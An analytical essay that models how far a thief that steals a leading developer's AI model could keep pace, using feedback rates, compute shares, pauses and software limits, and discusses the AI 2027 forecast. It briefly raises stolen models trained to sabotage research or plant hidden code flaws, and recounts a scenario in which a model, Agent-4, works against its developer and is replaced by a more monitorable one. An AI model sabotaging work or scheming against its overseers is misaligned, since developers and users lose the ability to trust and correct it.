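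A leader is more likely than a thief to delay its own work for safety. A pause like Anthropic's, to strengthen its security before training a new model, takes time and doesn't change r. But a permanent rule that people must approve each step limits how much research better AI can add, which could lower the leader's feedback from 1.2 to 0.96, just below the threshold. A thief that let its AI researchers work without supervision could have feedback of 1.2 with the same model. This is the clearest case in which the thief's returns could be higher than the leader's, but it assumes that unsupervised AI researchers make few serious mistakes.

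Public opposition could also hold back a leader more than a thief. Cunningham and colleagues report that local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An authoritarian state that stole the model could ignore such protests. It would then have more chips and progress faster, but r would change only if the extra chips shifted the balance between researchers and experiments.

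The thief also has reason to distrust the stolen model. The leader might have trained it to do poor research in unfamiliar surroundings, or to leave hidden flaws in the code it writes. The thief can't easily rule this out, and checking the model's work would slow research even if the model were sound. If half of the AI researchers checked the other half's work, research would slow by about 19% at Davidson and Houlden's median values, but r wouldn't change. If the thief instead relied on a fixed number of trusted people to check everything, they would soon become the bottleneck, and extra AI researchers would add almost nothing. The thief's r would then be close to zero, however good the stolen model was. Training a successor wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the stolen model would probably have written much of the successor's code and training data.

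## Would compounding progress let the thief overtake the leader?

Even if the thief steals the leader's best model, trusts it, and has the same r as the leader, it still lacks the leader's chips. To see how much this matters, we can assume that both developers have the same software on the day of the theft, that AI systems do all the research, and that each developer's compute stays fixed.

### The same path at a slower speed

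Both developers then follow the equation used earlier to compare the thief with itself:

growth rate of A = k × A^φ

Compute enters this equation only through k, which is θ × c^λ. If the thief has a fraction s of the leader's compute, its k is s^λ times the leader's, so at every level of software it improves s^λ times as fast. With a fifth of the leader's compute and a λ of 0.6, the median value Davidson and Houlden use, the thief improves at 0.2^0.6, or about 38%, of the leader's speed. It passes through the same levels of software as the leader but takes 2.6 times as long to reach each one.

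This also holds when experiments count as a separate input, because the thief has a fifth of the leader's researchers and a fifth of its experiments. Crowding helps the thief, because the leader's extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Without crowding (λ = 1), the thief would move at 20% of the leader's speed.

The next table shows how many times better the leader's software becomes than the thief's if the thief has a fifth of the compute, λ is 0.6 and the leader's first doubling takes a month.

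| r | After 6 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 43 |
| 1 | 13 | 173 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 32 | 300,000 | no limit |

When r is above one, each improvement speeds up the developer that makes it. This feedback helps both the thief and the leader, but the leader makes its improvements sooner, so the gap widens without limit. The figure of 300,000 indicates the direction of the change and is not a forecast, because the equation makes the leader's software infinitely efficient after about 15 months.

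When r is below one, the gap widens and then settles. The quantity Q, which is A^(β − λ) in this case, rises by a fixed amount each month, and the thief's rises by s^λ times the leader's amount. After a long time the starting values hardly matter, so the thief's Q is s^λ times the leader's. Converting back to software efficiency gives

thief's software ÷ leader's software = s^(λ/(β − λ)) = s^(r/(1 − r))

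With s at 0.2 and r at 0.7, the exponent is 2.33 and the eventual ratio is about 1/43. Crowding cancels out of the formula, so it affects only how long the gap takes to settle. That takes a very long time here, and the leader is only 21 times ahead after three years. If experiments carry half the weight in research, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the exponent doubles and the eventual ratio is about 1/1,800.

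### When the thief can still win

The simplest way for the thief to overtake the leader is to have more compute. A government could do this by pooling a whole country's chips to compete with a single company. If it ended up with twice the leader's compute, it would progress 1.5 times as fast as the leader from the day of the theft.

A software lead can also make up for a shortage of chips when r is above one, but it has to be large. The thief progresses faster than the leader only if its software is better by a factor of more than (1/s)^(r/(r − 1)). For a thief with a fifth of the compute, that factor is 15,625 when r is 1.2 and 25 when r is 2. Even when r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, it is about 9. Theft alone can't provide such a lead, because it brings the thief level with the leader at best. The thief might get slightly ahead by adding its own methods to the stolen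 ones, but not by a factor of 9.

Repeated thefts have the same limit. Each theft closes the gap, and the leader immediately starts to reopen it. A thief that could steal every new model would never be far behind, but it would get ahead only if the leader stopped making progress.

The thief has its best chance of catching up if the leader pauses. Since the thief takes 2.6 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, it catches up if the pause lasts at least 1.6 times as long as the time from the theft to the pause. If the leader pauses two months after the theft, the thief needs a little over three more months to catch up, and if the leader pauses after a year, the thief needs almost 20. With half of the leader's compute instead of a fifth, the thief would need about six months to catch up with a leader that paused after a year.

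The thief could also win with a higher r. Suppose it has a fifth of the compute and an r of 1.2, while a rule that people must approve each step holds the leader's feedback at 0.96, as in the earlier example. If λ is 0.6 and the leader's first doubling takes one month, the thief overtakes the leader after about two years and eight months. By then, both developers' software would be about 85 million times as efficient as on the day of the theft. The thief's higher r would therefore let it overtake the leader only if software can improve that much.

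### Limits to software progress

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, as it does in their estimate of r. They put that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

They reach this range in two steps. A human brain does roughly 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. AI training would therefore use about 10^4 times as many operations as human learning, a ratio they widen to between 10^2 and 10^6. They then estimate that the best possible software could learn between 10^4 and 10^10 times as efficiently as a brain.

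One reason is that a brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, which is far too little for its size by the standards of language models. Better teaching material and direct sharing of information between copies could add more. The separate guesses for these gains allowed up to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, but the final estimate is 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

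They admit that much of this is guesswork and call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty. Their estimates also go far beyond anything anyone has measured. The largest gain they cite is a 100-fold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

Even a distant limit on software improvement changes the race. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away, r drops below one after software has improved about 70-fold. The leader reaches that point first, so it slows down first. The next table applies Davidson and Houlden's rule to a leader and to a thief with a fifth of its compute, both starting from the stolen software. The leader's first doubling takes 11 days because Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times as fast.

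| Time after the theft | Leader's software compared with the thief's |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 47 times as good |
| 9 months | 2,300 times |
| 1 year | 1,500 times |
| 2 years | 80 times |
| 3 years | 22 times |

The gap peaks after about nine months and then shrinks, because the leader is running out of improvements while the thief still has easier ones to make. If both developers reached the limit, the thief would catch up completely. But a leader that was over 1,000 times ahead for several months might use that time to gain an advantage that would last after the gap closed, for instance by obtaining far more chips or disabling the thief's computers.

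How the gap closes also depends on how r falls. Davidson and Houlden assume a steady decline, but say this could easily be wrong in either direction. If r stayed high until software was close to the limit, the leader's advantage would grow for longer and then disappear more abruptly.

### How much progress fits into a year?

Davidson and Houlden ran their simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges for r, crowding, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limit. They measured the results in years of progress at the recent pace, including gains from better software and more compute.

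| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Effective training compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a 1,000-fold increase. If software supplied half of past progress, then with compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

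Fitting ten years of AI progress into one requires that the limit on software be distant and that r stay high until software gets close to it. They think fitting 30 years into one would take either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a new kind of AI that makes large gains without more effective compute.

They also tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the time needed to train each new AI system hardly altered the results. Starting earlier, when AI gradually speeds up research before full automation, raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from about 17% to 32%. They suggest the chance rose because that version uses a higher starting r and a more distant limit.

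These results apply to a developer with a constant stock of compute of unspecified size. In the example above, the leader makes about three years of progress in the first year and the thief about 1.6. A thief could therefore progress faster than any developer does today and still lose ground to the leader.

### A worked scenario: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) tells the best-known story of such a theft. It is a month-by-month forecast that draws on trend data and about 25 tabletop exercises. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the thief is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of highly capable AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

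The scenario measures feedback with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer improves its algorithms with AI than without it. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, and China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% by stealing the model that makes this possible. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal.

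They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The American government then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy starts going out of date immediately.

By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and a multiplier of 25, while DeepCent has 10% of the compute and a multiplier of 10. DeepCent is two months behind and progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

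The theft and the automation that followed cut the thief's delay from six months in 2026 to two months, but the software gap grew because progress is now much faster. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 equals about nine months of research without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August, so two months at that pace equals between 20 and 50 months of research without AI.

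If λ were 0.6, a thief with half the leader's compute would progress at 66% of the leader's speed. In the scenario, DeepCent progresses at half the leader's speed, which matches no crowding (λ = 1), although its weaker software also contributes to the slower pace. After American security catches the last Chinese spy, DeepCent has to train its own models, and the gap is expected to lengthen.

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them the leader, OpenBrain, slows down. In that ending, OpenBrain discovers in October 2027 that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. The company shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with a model that people can monitor more easily, which cuts OpenBrain's multiplier from 70 to 20.

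In November, as DeepCent catches up, the American government transfers most of the compute of five rival companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. OpenBrain's lead is still gone by December, but by February 2028 the company is slightly ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. In this story, the leader can slow down and still end up ahead only because it can obtain more compute.

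The story's acceleration depends on the assumption that r is above one. In Kokotajlo and his colleagues' model of the period after AI takes over coding, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, with compute fixed. They inferred r from a guess about how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next.

Elsewhere in the scenario, the cost of training a model of a given quality might halve only 5 to 10 times before levelling off, even if AI made research 100 times as fast. That is a gain of between 32-fold and about 1,000-fold, far below Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of a million-fold.

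In a second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), DeepCent again steals Agent-2 and is more than six months behind when it does.

### How the forecast changed

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues replaced the models behind the scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. With median values throughout, the gap between the two models is five years. About two of those years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model also left out the growing difficulty of research, so doubling the speed of research permanently doubled the growth of software. Counting compute for experiments as an input adds about a year, and slower growth in compute and staff adds another.

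They also moved their central case for the feedback from above the threshold to below it. The new model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, because they expect the supply of experiments to limit progress once coding is automated. With median values, if only research taste improves and compute stays fixed, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they get shorter at least as quickly as *AI 2027* assumed.

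The comparison with Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 is loose, because the two models measure doublings of different things. But it shows that careful forecasters still disagree about whether a value above or below one is more likely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also lets compute grow, so its progress can still be rapid when feedback from taste is weak. After adjusting the results by judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would take less than a year to go from automating coding to far exceeding the best people at almost every mental task. These are not the group's latest figures, since AI Futures Project, which publishes its work, lists updates to its timelines in April and August 2026.

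On either side of the threshold, a better-equipped leader stays ahead of a thief that has stolen from it once. The change in the central case therefore affects only how far ahead the leader gets and how much the thief would gain by stealing again.

### What preventing a theft is worth

When r is below one, preventing a theft delays the thief but doesn't change its eventual position relative to the leader, which depends on r and the thief's share of compute, not on its starting software. Limiting the thief's chips does change that position. When r is 0.7, halving the thief's compute from a fifth to a tenth of the leader's widens the eventual gap from 43-fold to 215-fold. The delay from preventing a theft can still be valuable, especially if the thief would otherwise need years to build its own AI researchers.

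When r is above one, the software gained in the theft keeps moving the thief further ahead of its own past level, even as the leader pulls further ahead of the thief. The leader's growing lead offers little reassurance if the danger is what the thief can do in absolute terms, such as breaking into computer networks or designing weapons. If software is approaching a limit, preventing the theft also delays the thief in reaching it.

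The value of preventing a second theft depends on how far the leader has advanced since the first. The table assumes that the thief steals again after six months and has a fifth of the leader's compute, that λ is 0.6, and that software progress has no limit.

| r | Thief's gain on the day of the second theft | What that gain is worth six months later | Leader's lead at 12 months with one theft | Leader's lead at 12 months with two thefts |
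|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9-fold | 3.5-fold | 9.1-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1 | 13-fold | 13-fold | 173-fold | 13-fold |
| 1.2 | 32-fold | 85-fold | 300,000-fold | 3,600-fold |

A leader that has already lost one model therefore still has much to protect. The stronger the feedback, the more a second theft is worth, because the leader has made more progress since the first. If r is 1.2, the second theft gives the thief a larger gain than the eightfold one from the first theft in the earlier examples.

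The same arithmetic explains the choice China's leaders face in *AI 2027* between stealing a model early and waiting for a better one. If a thief can steal only once, waiting gives it better software at every date after the later theft, as long as the leader keeps moving faster than the thief would. With r at 1.2, a thief that waits six months has software 85 times as good at the end of the year as one that stole at the start. But it goes without the model while it waits, and the leader's security may improve enough to prevent the theft. The thief therefore has reason to steal a weaker model early if security is improving, and to wait if it isn't. Security has to keep improving as models do, because a leader that secures its weights only once, when AI first becomes useful for research, will be exposed when they are worth most.

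Theft also removes the leader's ability to pause without losing its lead. Suppose the thief already has its own AI researchers, software an eighth as good as the leader's, and a fifth of the leader's compute. If the leader's next software doubling would have taken a month, then without a theft the leader could pause for about five and a half months before the thief drew level when r is 0.7, and for about nine months when r is 1.2. If the thief steals the leader's software on the day the pause begins, it draws level that day.
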